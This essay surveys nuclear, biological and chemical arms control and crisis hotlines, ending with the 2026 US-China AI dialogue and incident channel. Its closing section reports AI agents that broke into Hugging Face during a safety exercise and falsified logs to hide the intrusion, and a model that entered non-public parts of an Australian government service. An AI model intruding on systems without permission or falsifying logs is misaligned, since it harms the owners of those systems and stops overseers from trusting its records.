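Members review the treaty every few years and try to agree on a final document. They last agreed on one in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). In May 2026 they failed for the third time in a row. The conference president said one important reason was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Diplomats quoted in Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) said the United States insisted on keeping the sentence. Iran rejected it and objected to the removal of a passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear plants.

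By then the draft had lost most of its content. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that negotiators had cut an expression of concern about North Korea and a direct call for talks on a successor to New START. Russia's foreign ministry did not consider the lack of a document a tragedy, according to RIA Novosti. That view is reasonable, since the treaty remains in force and survived a similar failure in 2005. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames the habit of letting one regional dispute decide the outcome.

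Iran itself is a more serious problem for the treaty. The United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, and the United States and Israel began a war against it on 28 February 2026. AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) reports that Iran had still not let inspectors into the bombed sites when the conference ended. In October a member of Iran's parliament said that ten proposals to leave the treaty were under consideration, according to the Iranian news site Tabnak's summary of an article by Hossein Mousavian, a former Iranian diplomat. Mousavian advises against leaving because he thinks it would invite another attack before Iran had a weapon to deter one. But other governments may notice that inspection did not protect Iran, while North Korea left the treaty, built a bomb and has not suffered a comparable attack.

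Many states without nuclear weapons also think the five recognised powers have ignored Article VI. Some support a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons. It took effect in 2021, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it. At the treaty's first review conference, which opened on 30 November 2026, South Africa's foreign minister said that international tension made disarmament more urgent, according to Africanews' *South Africa says global tensions 'no reason' to slow down nuclear disarmament* (2026).

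Restraint on nuclear testing is also under strain. A 1996 treaty would ban all nuclear explosions but has never come into force. The United States and China signed it without ratifying it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START* reports that American officials accuse China of a secret test in 2020 and that Trump has threatened to resume testing "on an equal basis". Resumed testing would probably help China most, since it has carried out about 45 tests and the United States more than a thousand. It would also break a promise to the states that agreed in 1995 to extend the NPT indefinitely, partly in return for a test ban.

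Petrovics (2026) argues in the Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* that Russia and China now obstruct sanctions they once supported. Russia helped negotiate the 2015 agreement limiting Iran's nuclear programme, and both countries voted for sanctions on North Korea. Since then, Russia has come to rely on Iranian and North Korean arms for its war in Ukraine, and China has become a major buyer of Iranian oil. In 2022 both countries vetoed new United Nations sanctions on North Korea, and in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel that monitored the existing ones.

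The record supports Petrovics on sanctions, though the United States shares the blame for the breakdown over Iran because it left the 2015 agreement in 2018. But refusing to punish a state is different from helping it build a bomb. Petrovics reports that Russia has supported North Korea's space programme, which could also improve its missiles. Even so, Russia and China still benefit from being among the few states with nuclear weapons.

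### What denial depends on

Keeping nuclear weapons from other states is feasible largely because the material for them is scarce. Natural uranium is about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, so a typical enrichment plant has to process about six tonnes of it to get enough uranium-235 for one bomb. States can watch for such plants, whereas anyone can copy an AI model once its developer has published it. This is one difficulty for proposals to create an IAEA for AI.

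The number of suppliers also matters. Seven governments could settle export rules in London in 1975, but the Nuclear Suppliers Group now has 48 members and decides by consensus. Khan's network showed that private companies can supply much of what a determined state needs, one part at a time.

Above all, the leading powers have to agree on which states must not get nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to prevent a West German bomb, and each could put pressure on its own allies. In the Maddux and Macdonald forum, Macdonald asked whether China would cooperate as the Soviet Union had. China has opposed putting enough pressure on North Korea to bring down its government, because a collapse could send refugees into China.

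## The bans on biological and chemical weapons

The bans on biological and chemical weapons apply equally to all their members, including the great powers, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons and denies them to everyone else. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union violated it on an enormous scale. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 created a permanent inspectorate, which has overseen the destruction of every stockpile that members declared.

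The Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention extend the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of gas and germs in war but let states make and store them. Many governments joined the protocol on the understanding that they could use these weapons if attacked with them, so it was mainly a promise not to use them first.

### How the two bans work

| | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
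|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1975 | 1997 |
| What members give up | Developing, making, acquiring and keeping germs and toxins for hostile purposes | The same for toxic chemicals, and using them |
| Declarations | Voluntary yearly reports | Compulsory, covering weapons, weapons plants and much of the civilian chemical industry |
| Routine inspections | None | At declared sites |
| Inspections on suspicion | None | At any site, if another member asks |
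| Where members complain | The UN Security Council, where five states have a veto | The organisation's Executive Council, where nobody has one |
| Permanent staff | A handful of officials in Geneva | The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague |

Both conventions define a weapon by its purpose, a rule known as the general purpose criterion. A member may hold a germ or a toxic chemical only for a permitted purpose, such as testing a vaccine, and only in types and quantities that fit that purpose. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) points out that the rule also covers germs nobody has discovered yet. But an inspector who finds anthrax has to judge what its owner intends to use it for.

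The chemical convention's three lists of chemicals make that judgement easier. The first contains nerve agents and other substances with almost no peaceful use, and a member country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total. The second contains chemicals that industry uses in smaller amounts, and the third contains those it uses in larger amounts. The more useful a chemical is for weapons, the less of it a plant can handle before the government has to declare the plant.

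A member that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection. Inspectors can set out at 12 hours' notice, and the accused state cannot refuse them, though it may cover sensitive equipment unrelated to chemical weapons (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). The Executive Council can stop an inspection it thinks frivolous, but only by a three-quarters vote. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, probably because the accuser would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing.

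### Why only one ban has inspectors

President Nixon ended the American germ weapons programme in November 1969, before the United States negotiated the ban. His advisers had told him that germs acted slowly, depended on the weather and added little to a nuclear arsenal. They also worried that poorer countries could copy such weapons cheaply. The treaty therefore required nothing new of the United States, which makes it shallow by the test of Downs and colleagues. The Soviet Union would not accept foreign inspectors, and the United States did not think the weapons important enough to insist.

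Chemical weapons mattered more to armies than biological weapons did. The superpowers still held tens of thousands of tonnes of them in the 1980s, and Iraq was using gas against Iran. Neither superpower would scrap such an arsenal on trust. In 1987 Gorbachev's government accepted compulsory challenge inspections, as it had accepted inspectors for the INF Treaty. Chemical companies helped work out the rules and tested them in their own plants.

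Chemicals are also easier to count than bacteria, because a state that wants enough nerve agent for a war has to buy and process many tonnes of ingredients. By contrast, one gram of a bacterium that doubles every hour becomes about a tonne after 20 hours, given enough nutrients and a large enough tank. Inspectors who tracked bacteria the way the IAEA accounts for plutonium would therefore learn very little about a laboratory that can regrow its stock overnight.

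### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union had worked on germ weapons since the 1920s. About two years after it signed the convention, it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that posed as a civilian drug company. Leading Soviet biologists had persuaded the government that genetic engineering would make new weapons possible and that the country was falling behind.

Cross and Carus estimate in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* that the Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people over more than six decades. Most other countries' programmes had fewer than 100 staff. Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy director, later wrote that one plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could make 300 tonnes of anthrax in a single wartime production run. Soviet scientists also bred strains of plague and anthrax that resisted antibiotics.

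Some of Alibek's claims rest on his word alone. Western researchers have found very little evidence of how Soviet commanders meant to use the weapons, and Cross and Carus doubt that the commanders had a battlefield plan. Large programmes kept few finished weapons and relied on factories that could fill more when war came, so an inspector looking for a stockpile at Stepnogorsk in peacetime might have found only idle production tanks.

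In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB removed the hospital records. The following year the United States accused Moscow of breaking the convention but could not prove it, and some American scientists found the meat explanation plausible. The question stayed open until the early 1990s, when a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson interviewed survivors and families and mapped where the victims had been. On a single day, most of them had been at home or at work in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

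The first senior defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and fled to Britain in 1989. He described work on antibiotic-resistant plague and on missiles to deliver it. The British and American governments complained to Gorbachev in private, because they wanted his help in ending the Cold War. In January 1991 Gorbachev let experts from both countries visit four sites, where they saw chambers for testing germ aerosols that their hosts could not convincingly explain. Alibek joined a return visit to the United States that December. Soviet officials had told their scientists that the Americans were cheating too, but he found derelict buildings and no weapons programme. He left for America the next year.

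Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed and said that he had ended it. That September, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit each other's biological sites. Inspectors could go to any non-military site, take samples and interview staff, and visits to military sites would follow. The non-military visits took place in 1993 and 1994. Russian inspectors chose drug-company plants in America and Britain, and claimed to find signs of weapons work there. The three governments never agreed on rules for the military sites, and the visits stopped. Russia has never opened its main military biological laboratories to foreign inspectors. In an April 2025 report cited by Cross and Carus, the American government still maintained that Russia has an offensive programme.

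The convention was in force for 17 years before Russia admitted the programme. With a detection lag of 17 years and each year's payoff weighted at 0.9 of the year before, d^k in the earlier detection formula is 0.17. If compliance is worth 3 a year and mutual arming 1, a state does better to comply only if cheating would bring it less than about 3.4 a year. A ban without verification can therefore restrain only states with almost no interest in the weapon, a description that fits the United States after 1969 fairly well.

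The formula overstates how well the convention deters cheating, because it assumes that the victims would arm once they found out. Neither Britain nor the United States did, and a cheat that expected this had even less to fear. Members that didn't want germ weapons had no reason to arm or leave, so the treaty survived the exposure.

The lack of inspectors also made it easier for Soviet scientists to justify the cheating. Those who believed that America had a secret programme could think of their own as a defence. Inspections of American sites in the 1970s might have weakened that justification, though the leaders who started the Soviet programme may not have needed it.

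### The protocol that failed in 2001

The Soviet revelations persuaded members to negotiate an additional agreement, or protocol, on verification. States would declare their most relevant sites, such as vaccine plants and laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A new organisation would visit some of these at random and investigate accusations. A negotiating text from the BWC Ad Hoc Group (1997) gave each state 60 days to submit its first declaration. Negotiators put square brackets around disputed wording, including the number 60, the organisation and the word "verification".

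The United States rejected the draft protocol in July 2001, six years into the talks. Its chief negotiator, Donald Mahley, said that the protocol would not catch cheats and would put defence and business secrets at risk. The United States had the world's largest biotechnology industry and biodefence programme, so it had the most secrets to protect. That September the New York Times reported that American agencies had secretly built a small germ factory from commercial equipment and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb. The government said the work was defensive, but foreign inspectors might have disagreed.

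Mahley was right that inspectors would struggle. Suppose a country has 1,000 declared laboratories and one of them makes weapons. Inspectors visit them all, have a 60 per cent chance of recognising the guilty one, and wrongly suspect one innocent laboratory in 20. They will suspect about 50 innocent laboratories, so a suspected laboratory has about a 1 per cent chance of being guilty. Inspectors at chemical plants do better because traces of nerve agent are hard to explain away. Suppose one of 1,000 plants is guilty, and inspectors have a 90 per cent chance of recognising it and wrongly suspect one innocent plant in 1,000. A suspected plant would then have almost a 50 per cent chance of being guilty.

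But his objection is weaker for a programme as large as the Soviet one. The visitors in 1991 saw only what their hosts chose to show them and were still convinced that they had seen weapons work. Regular visits would probably have made Biopreparat harder to run, even if the visitors could not have found a small laboratory on a military base.

The United States was one of several countries with objections to the protocol. China, Iran and several others wanted it to loosen export controls on biological equipment, and Russia wanted definitions that might have narrowed the ban. In December 2001 the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the talks never resumed.

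### The talks since 2022

By 2022 the convention had 184 members, according to CBW Events. A review conference that year set up the BWC Working Group to strengthen the convention. The group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) repeats its instructions to develop "specific and effective measures, including possible legally-binding measures". The group decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

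The working group on strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) was supposed to finish in 2025 but did not do so at its December session. The member states' annual meeting that followed lasted one day instead of three. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* reports that Russia had blocked the agenda, but the draft official report of the BWC Meeting of States Parties (2025) records that the meeting adopted an agenda.

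The group made more progress in 2026. During their February meeting, delegates raised the share of the final report they had agreed on from about 60 per cent to 75 per cent. By the end of August the share was 93.5 per cent, including passages agreed only informally, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). But every agreed passage is provisional until members accept the whole report, and they had left the hardest subjects until last.

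The draft would create a panel of up to 25 scientists to report on new developments. CBW Events' *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections* (2025) describes how the panel's powers follow those of the chemical convention's scientific board. A second body would help poorer members use biology for peaceful purposes. On verification, members agree only that the next review conference, in 2027, should set up another working group to discuss it.

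They have disagreed even about what that group may discuss. In February the United States wanted it to consider only the bans on making and keeping weapons, while others wanted it to consider the whole convention, including the promise to share peaceful technology. In August the Dutch diplomat leading talks on the subject proposed a list drawn from the convention's first article. A United Nations transcript records that the list covers forbidden activities, germs and toxins, their quantities, and the equipment for delivering them. Delegates accepted almost all of it. They had not settled whether any eventual system would be "legally binding", a phrase the United States had questioned earlier that week.

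Iran and Russia have raised most of the objections to the package as a whole, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) singles out export controls as a subject of deep dispute, as they were in 2001. Some countries want easier access to biological materials, and others insist on their right to refuse a sale.

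The group's final session was scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that the whole process might implode without a deal. Some delegates privately wondered whether a different forum might do better, and CBW Events suggests the Geneva Protocol as the obvious choice. A deal would give the convention a stronger scientific staff and a place to discuss verification, but the convention would still have no inspectors.

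On 23 September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an "AI verification system that everyone can trust". In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) notes that Russia called the idea brilliant. He doubts that AI could verify the treaty by itself, but thinks the speech gave other members a chance to draw a reluctant United States back into discussing verification.

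Washington published no plan, but it held a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December. There, Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, suggested that AI could help governments fill in their yearly reports, watch supply chains and spot suspicious research. According to The Trench, he mentioned verification in his last paragraph without connecting it to AI, and the officials avoided a question about how an AI system would verify compliance. CBW Events' accounts of the February and August sessions describe American objections on scope, funding and wording, but no American proposal for an AI system.

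AI could search scientific papers and purchase records for signs of a weapons programme faster than analysts can. But scientists in a secret programme don't publish their work, and if AI flagged a suspicious fermenter, it would be as hard to establish what the fermenter was for as if a human inspector had found it. Russia might also doubt the findings of an American system, much as Saddam Hussein doubted that UN inspectors were independent.

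### Chemical weapons since 1997

Eight members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared just over 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons. Russia held about 40,000 tonnes and the United States about 28,000. Inspectors watched both countries destroy their stockpiles. Both missed the original 2007 deadline and the extended 2012 one, largely because destruction was expensive and, in the United States, because people living near the sites objected to incinerators. The United States spent about a billion dollars on a destruction plant in Russia. Russia finished in September 2017 and the United States in July 2023. No other treaty has removed a whole class of declared weapons from the great powers' arsenals under international inspection.

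Inspectors can confirm the destruction of only the weapons a state declares. In March 2018, less than six months after Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile, a Novichok nerve agent, a type first made in the Soviet Union, poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England. A local woman later died after handling a discarded bottle that contained the poison. OPCW laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the nerve agent. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, but Russia denied responsibility. The United States and more than 20 other countries together expelled about 150 Russian diplomats.

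Some cooperation continued after the attack. In November 2019 the convention's members, including Russia, agreed by consensus to add Novichok agents to the list of the most dangerous chemicals. But in August 2020 another Novichok agent nearly killed the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who died in a prison camp in 2024. In July 2026 Britain imposed sanctions on seven Russian scientists and two laboratories, accusing them of helping to develop the Salisbury poison and a chemical that it believes killed Navalny (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks*, 2026). The United States has also accused Russia of using a choking agent against Ukrainian troops, which Russia denies.

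Syria shows how much enforcement depends on the great powers. In August 2013 a sarin attack on rebel-held suburbs of Damascus killed hundreds of people. President Obama threatened air strikes, and Russia, Syria's ally, then agreed with the United States on a plan to eliminate Syria's chemical weapons. Syria joined the convention and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals within a year. American threats and Russian influence together brought about a disarmament that neither government could easily have achieved alone.

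This cooperation did not last. Syria had hidden part of its arsenal, and its forces went on to use chlorine and sarin. When a joint inquiry by the UN and the OPCW blamed the government for a sarin attack in 2017, Russia vetoed its renewal. The United States struck Syria with missiles that year, and again with Britain and France in 2018. OPCW members then voted, over Russian and Chinese opposition, to let the organisation identify attackers itself, and they suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. Inspectors gained wider access only after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024.

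The chemical inspectors therefore had better evidence than anyone had about Biopreparat, but that evidence did not determine how governments would respond. Russia could not veto an OPCW finding under the convention, but it could still protect Syria in the Security Council, the only body that can impose sanctions binding on every country.

### Taboo or low usefulness?

Scholars disagree about why so few states have acquired or used biological weapons. Some point to a taboo, since most people find spreading disease on purpose abhorrent and a government caught doing it would be disgraced. Others argue that the weapons are not very useful, because they take days to work, the wind can carry them the wrong way, and a contagious germ may spread back to the country that released it.

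Cross and Carus think the low usefulness of biological weapons explains restraint better than the taboo against them does. They count only about two dozen countries with organised biological weapons programmes since 1900, and nearly all were small and short-lived and never produced an effective weapon. Only Japan used such weapons on a large scale, against China in the Second World War. They think governments readily sign away weapons that seem useless, especially when signing improves their standing. They also argue that if the taboo were the main restraint, programmes should have multiplied as the norm came under challenge in recent years, and that no evidence suggests they have.

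By one count, the number of active offensive biological weapons programmes peaked at ten in the late 1970s, just after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect. If the taboo against these weapons had been strong, the number should have fallen.

The Soviet programme is the strongest evidence against them. They call it anomalous, but the Soviet Union was one of the two states best able to judge what a large programme could achieve. The other, the United States, sprayed germs from aircraft over the Pacific in the 1960s and infected caged monkeys on barges many miles downwind. Nixon's advisers thought that germs could kill but added little to nuclear weapons. A state without nuclear weapons might have reached a different conclusion.

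Rare use is also weak evidence of low usefulness. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, yet governments value nuclear weapons more than any other. Some programmes also ended for reasons other than a loss of interest. Cross and Carus themselves attribute the end of the Rhodesian, South African and Iraqi programmes largely to changes of regime. Their claim that the number of programmes is at a record low is also weakened by their belief that intelligence agencies can rarely detect a small one.

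The two explanations overlap more than Cross and Carus allow. Both writers say that germ weapons make poor deterrents because a state would have to announce that it had them, which the near-universal ban makes unacceptable. If so, the taboo helps make the weapons useless. It also explains why governments hide their programmes so carefully. Secrecy makes it harder to train troops and threaten an enemy, which supports Trager's view that even a ban that some states break can be useful.

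Since 1945, states have used chemical weapons far more often than biological ones, against Iranian soldiers, Syrian towns and individual exiles, even though chemical weapons are subject to a stricter treaty and a taboo at least as old. The attackers usually had an immediate purpose and a victim who could not retaliate in kind. The comparison is rough, and the gap may be smaller than it looks because some biological attacks may have been mistaken for natural illness. Even so, the greater usefulness of chemical weapons seems to explain most of the difference. The taboo does more to explain why even the attackers deny using them.

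## Hotlines and warnings, from 1963 to the AI incident channel of 2026

The OPCW's laboratories identified the Salisbury poison after the harm was done. A warning channel is meant to be used earlier, when a government has seen something alarming but has not yet decided how to respond. If the cause was an accident, the rival may be the only one who knows, and the channel lets it explain before anyone acts on a wrong guess.

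Explanations are cheap, though, and an attacker would also like people to believe it. Suppose a government finds an intruder in its power grid and thinks a deliberate attack is 60 per cent likely. Its rival then sends a message calling the intrusion an accident. Let q be the probability of an attack before the message, a the chance that an attacker would send such a message, and b the chance that a government responsible for an accident would send it. After the message, the probability of an attack is:

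q·a / [q·a + (1 − q)·b]

If a and b are equal, the probability stays at 60 per cent and the message is useless. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.9, the probability falls to 14 per cent. The message must therefore be one an attacker would rarely send. A sender can make its message checkable, for example by naming the machines the intruder is using and saying when it will shut them down. The sender can also accept some harm to itself by admitting a security failure that an attacker would have no reason to reveal.

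A channel also makes silence evidence of guilt. With the same figures, a government that hears nothing should raise its estimate from 60 to 93 per cent. A rival that is slow to discover its own accident therefore looks guiltier than it would without a channel.

### The lines between Washington and Moscow

During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials needed almost twelve hours to receive and decode Khrushchev's first long offer of a settlement. He broadcast his final acceptance on Radio Moscow to save time. In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to install a direct line, which opened that August. It used teletype machines, although people often picture a red telephone. Each side wrote in its own language. Because the messages were written, leaders had time to consult and nobody had to interpret a tone of voice.

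President Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, exchanged about twenty messages on the hotline during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and an American carrier sent aircraft towards the fighting. Johnson told Kosygin that the aircraft were going only to investigate. Soviet ships shadowing the American fleet could see where the aircraft went, so Kosygin could check what Johnson had told him. Two days later Kosygin used the hotline to threaten military action if Israel did not stop its advance, and Johnson moved the fleet closer to Syria.

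Leaders have also lied over the hotline. When President Carter used it in December 1979 to protest against the invasion of Afghanistan, Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for help, though Soviet troops had just killed its leader.

Captains in a confrontation at sea have to act before leaders can exchange telegrams. In the 1960s American and Soviet crews harassed each other at sea, and in May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two successive days. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 required captains to keep clear of each other, announce manoeuvres with agreed signals, and refrain from simulating attacks by aiming guns at the other side's ships. Naval officers from both countries met every year to review complaints. By one widely quoted count, serious incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 by 1974.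 The agreement could not prevent deliberate collisions. In February 1988 Soviet ships bumped two American warships that were crossing Soviet waters in the Black Sea to assert a right of passage.

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open nuclear risk reduction centres in both capitals, where duty officers handle routine notices without involving a president. A 1988 agreement requires each side to give at least 24 hours' notice of any long-range missile launch and to state the launch and impact areas. The centres also exchanged more than 25,000 notices under New START. Handling these notices keeps staff in practice and helps them detect a broken connection quickly.

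These habits have outlasted the treaties. When Russia suspended New START in 2023, it said it would keep sending launch notices. In November 2024 it used the centres to give the United States about half an hour's warning before firing a new intermediate-range missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The 1988 agreement does not cover missiles of that range, but Russia evidently did not want American radar crews to have to guess what it had launched.

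A government can receive a warning and still fail to pass it to the people who need it. Norway notified Russia weeks before launching a research rocket in January 1995, but the notice did not reach the Russian radar operators, who thought the rocket might be an American missile fired from a submarine. Boris Yeltsin had his nuclear briefcase open before the operators saw that the rocket was flying away from Russia.

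In 2013 Washington and Moscow agreed to use the centres for cyber incidents too. On 31 October 2016 the Obama administration sent a message over the link, warning Russia not to interfere in the American election. This is perhaps the nearest precedent for an AI channel, and it is not very encouraging, because Russia's interference was deliberate and its hackers had already stolen Democratic Party emails and passed them on for publication.

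### Calls that Beijing did not take

The United States and China agreed on a hotline between their presidents in 1998 and another between their defence ministries in 2008. China has often declined to use them. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, which Washington said was a mistake, President Jiang Zemin would not take President Clinton's call for a week. On 1 April 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan island. The fighter pilot died, and the American crew of 24 made an emergency landing on the island. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, spent about twelve hours trying to reach Chinese officials, who did not answer.

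In February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, and the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, immediately asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. China refused, and later said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

Chinese officials have compared crisis lines to seat belts that encourage a driver to speed. American ships and aircraft patrol near China's coast, and Beijing wants them to leave, so it has little interest in making the patrols safer. Uncertainty about how China would react may also discourage the patrols. Refusing a call is also an easy way to show anger. A more practical reason for not answering is that officials below the top leadership may have nothing to say until the leaders settle on a position.

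China accepts some kinds of warning. It signed a missile launch notification agreement with Russia in 2009, and it told the United States before it tested a long-range missile over the Pacific in September 2024. A call has also helped at least once. In October 2020, American intelligence suggested that Beijing feared an attack, and General Mark Milley, the highest-ranking American military officer, telephoned his Chinese counterpart to say that none was coming.

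The American and Chinese militaries are again working on crisis communication. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that Beijing suspended a military hotline in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed in November 2023 to restore it but have used it little. In September 2026 the two governments said they would hurry to finish a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention, and a new working group on the subject met in Washington on 2 and 3 November.

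### Talks on AI since 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI and the Chinese about American export restrictions, and they issued no joint statement. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country had to change anything it was known to be doing, and neither could check what the other connected to its nuclear forces. The affirmation was still the first time the two leaders had publicly agreed on a limit for military AI.

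Under Trump, the Treasury took over the subject from diplomats. At the Beijing summit of May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China were discussing safeguards for the most powerful models. According to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, he did not think the talks would be happening if China were ahead. Shanghai's Fudan University (2026) wrote that the summit had helped bring AI into a more pragmatic dialogue. Other Chinese commentators were suspicious, and by July some were saying that Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, Asia Times reports.

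Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng settled the outline during trade consultations from 20 to 23 September, just before Xi and Trump met in Washington. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports, citing China's commerce ministry, that the two men lead the dialogue and had already held its first session. An arrangement inside the trade talks has the attention of senior officials who meet often, but it may also suffer whenever they quarrel over chips or tariffs.

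The two governments then published separate accounts of what their leaders had agreed. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the American account, and *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* (The Straits Times) quotes the Chinese foreign ministry.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
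| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Warning channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Choice of term | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | China "respects the US side's wording" |
| Definition of an incident | None | None |

The quarrel over the name is mostly harmless, but an official who took "super intelligence" literally might leave out the ordinary AI agents that caused the incidents of 2026. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* notes that Beijing neither confirmed nor denied Trump's claim that Xi liked the new term.

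Their larger aims differ more. China's foreign ministry described the dialogue as a path towards global governance of AI with a central role for the United Nations, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not drift towards global governance. A channel between the two governments can work without settling this disagreement, provided neither tries to turn it into something else.

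In a speech on 10 November to the National Committee on US-China Relations, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to protect both countries and prevent misunderstandings. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgement "firmly in command". He also said they were setting up a direct way to warn each other promptly of serious incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) describes a narrower channel, in which each government would report incidents involving its own models. If that is right, a government that had suffered an attack might need another way to ask who was responsible.

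### What Shenzhen added

It is unclear whether the November round took place. As of 17 November, two days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the governments had announced no date for it. The two leaders discussed AI there, but the published accounts don't mention a formal session led by Bessent and He.

Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. That would go well beyond the nuclear statement of 2024. The Chinese account in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026) is vaguer. It quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it doesn't mention military operations. The United States had not published its own account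 when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared. Asked what minimal safeguards on AI would involve, Trump said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

The understanding therefore rests mainly on Bessent's word. It also leaves open what counts as a major operation, and whether a person who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds is "involved".

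When Putin joined them that afternoon, Xi separately called for the three countries to set up crisis communication and prevention mechanisms to reduce misjudgment and keep frictions from escalating, according to Xinhua's *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026). The three-power declaration promises a dialogue on nuclear risks but does not include these mechanisms.

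The idea is notable coming from Beijing, because China has been the hardest of the three to reach in a crisis. But Xi also asked the others not to challenge one another's red lines, which suggests he still sees crisis prevention as persuading American forces to keep away. In a three-way system, a government that would tell one rival about an embarrassing accident might be much less willing to tell two. Washington and Moscow already have working lines, so most of the gain would come from a reliable one between Washington and Beijing.

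### The agents that broke into outside systems

AI agents are programs that carry out long tasks on their own, often on the internet. In 2026, some of them entered computer systems without permission. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that during a safety exercise nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and falsified logs to try to hide the intrusion. Earlier, in June, an OpenAI model had entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model reached individual patients' records.

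Both intrusions happened while the company was training or testing its models. No one had ordered an attack on either victim, and both victims were in friendly countries. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher, wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure instead, it was unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

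The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Washington could not have warned anyone before then because the company did not yet know, which is worrying for anyone designing a warning system.

### What a working channel needs

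Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. Without such rules, a company may prefer to investigate an incident quietly, and its lawyers may advise it to. Missile launches never raised this problem, because armed forces own their missiles.

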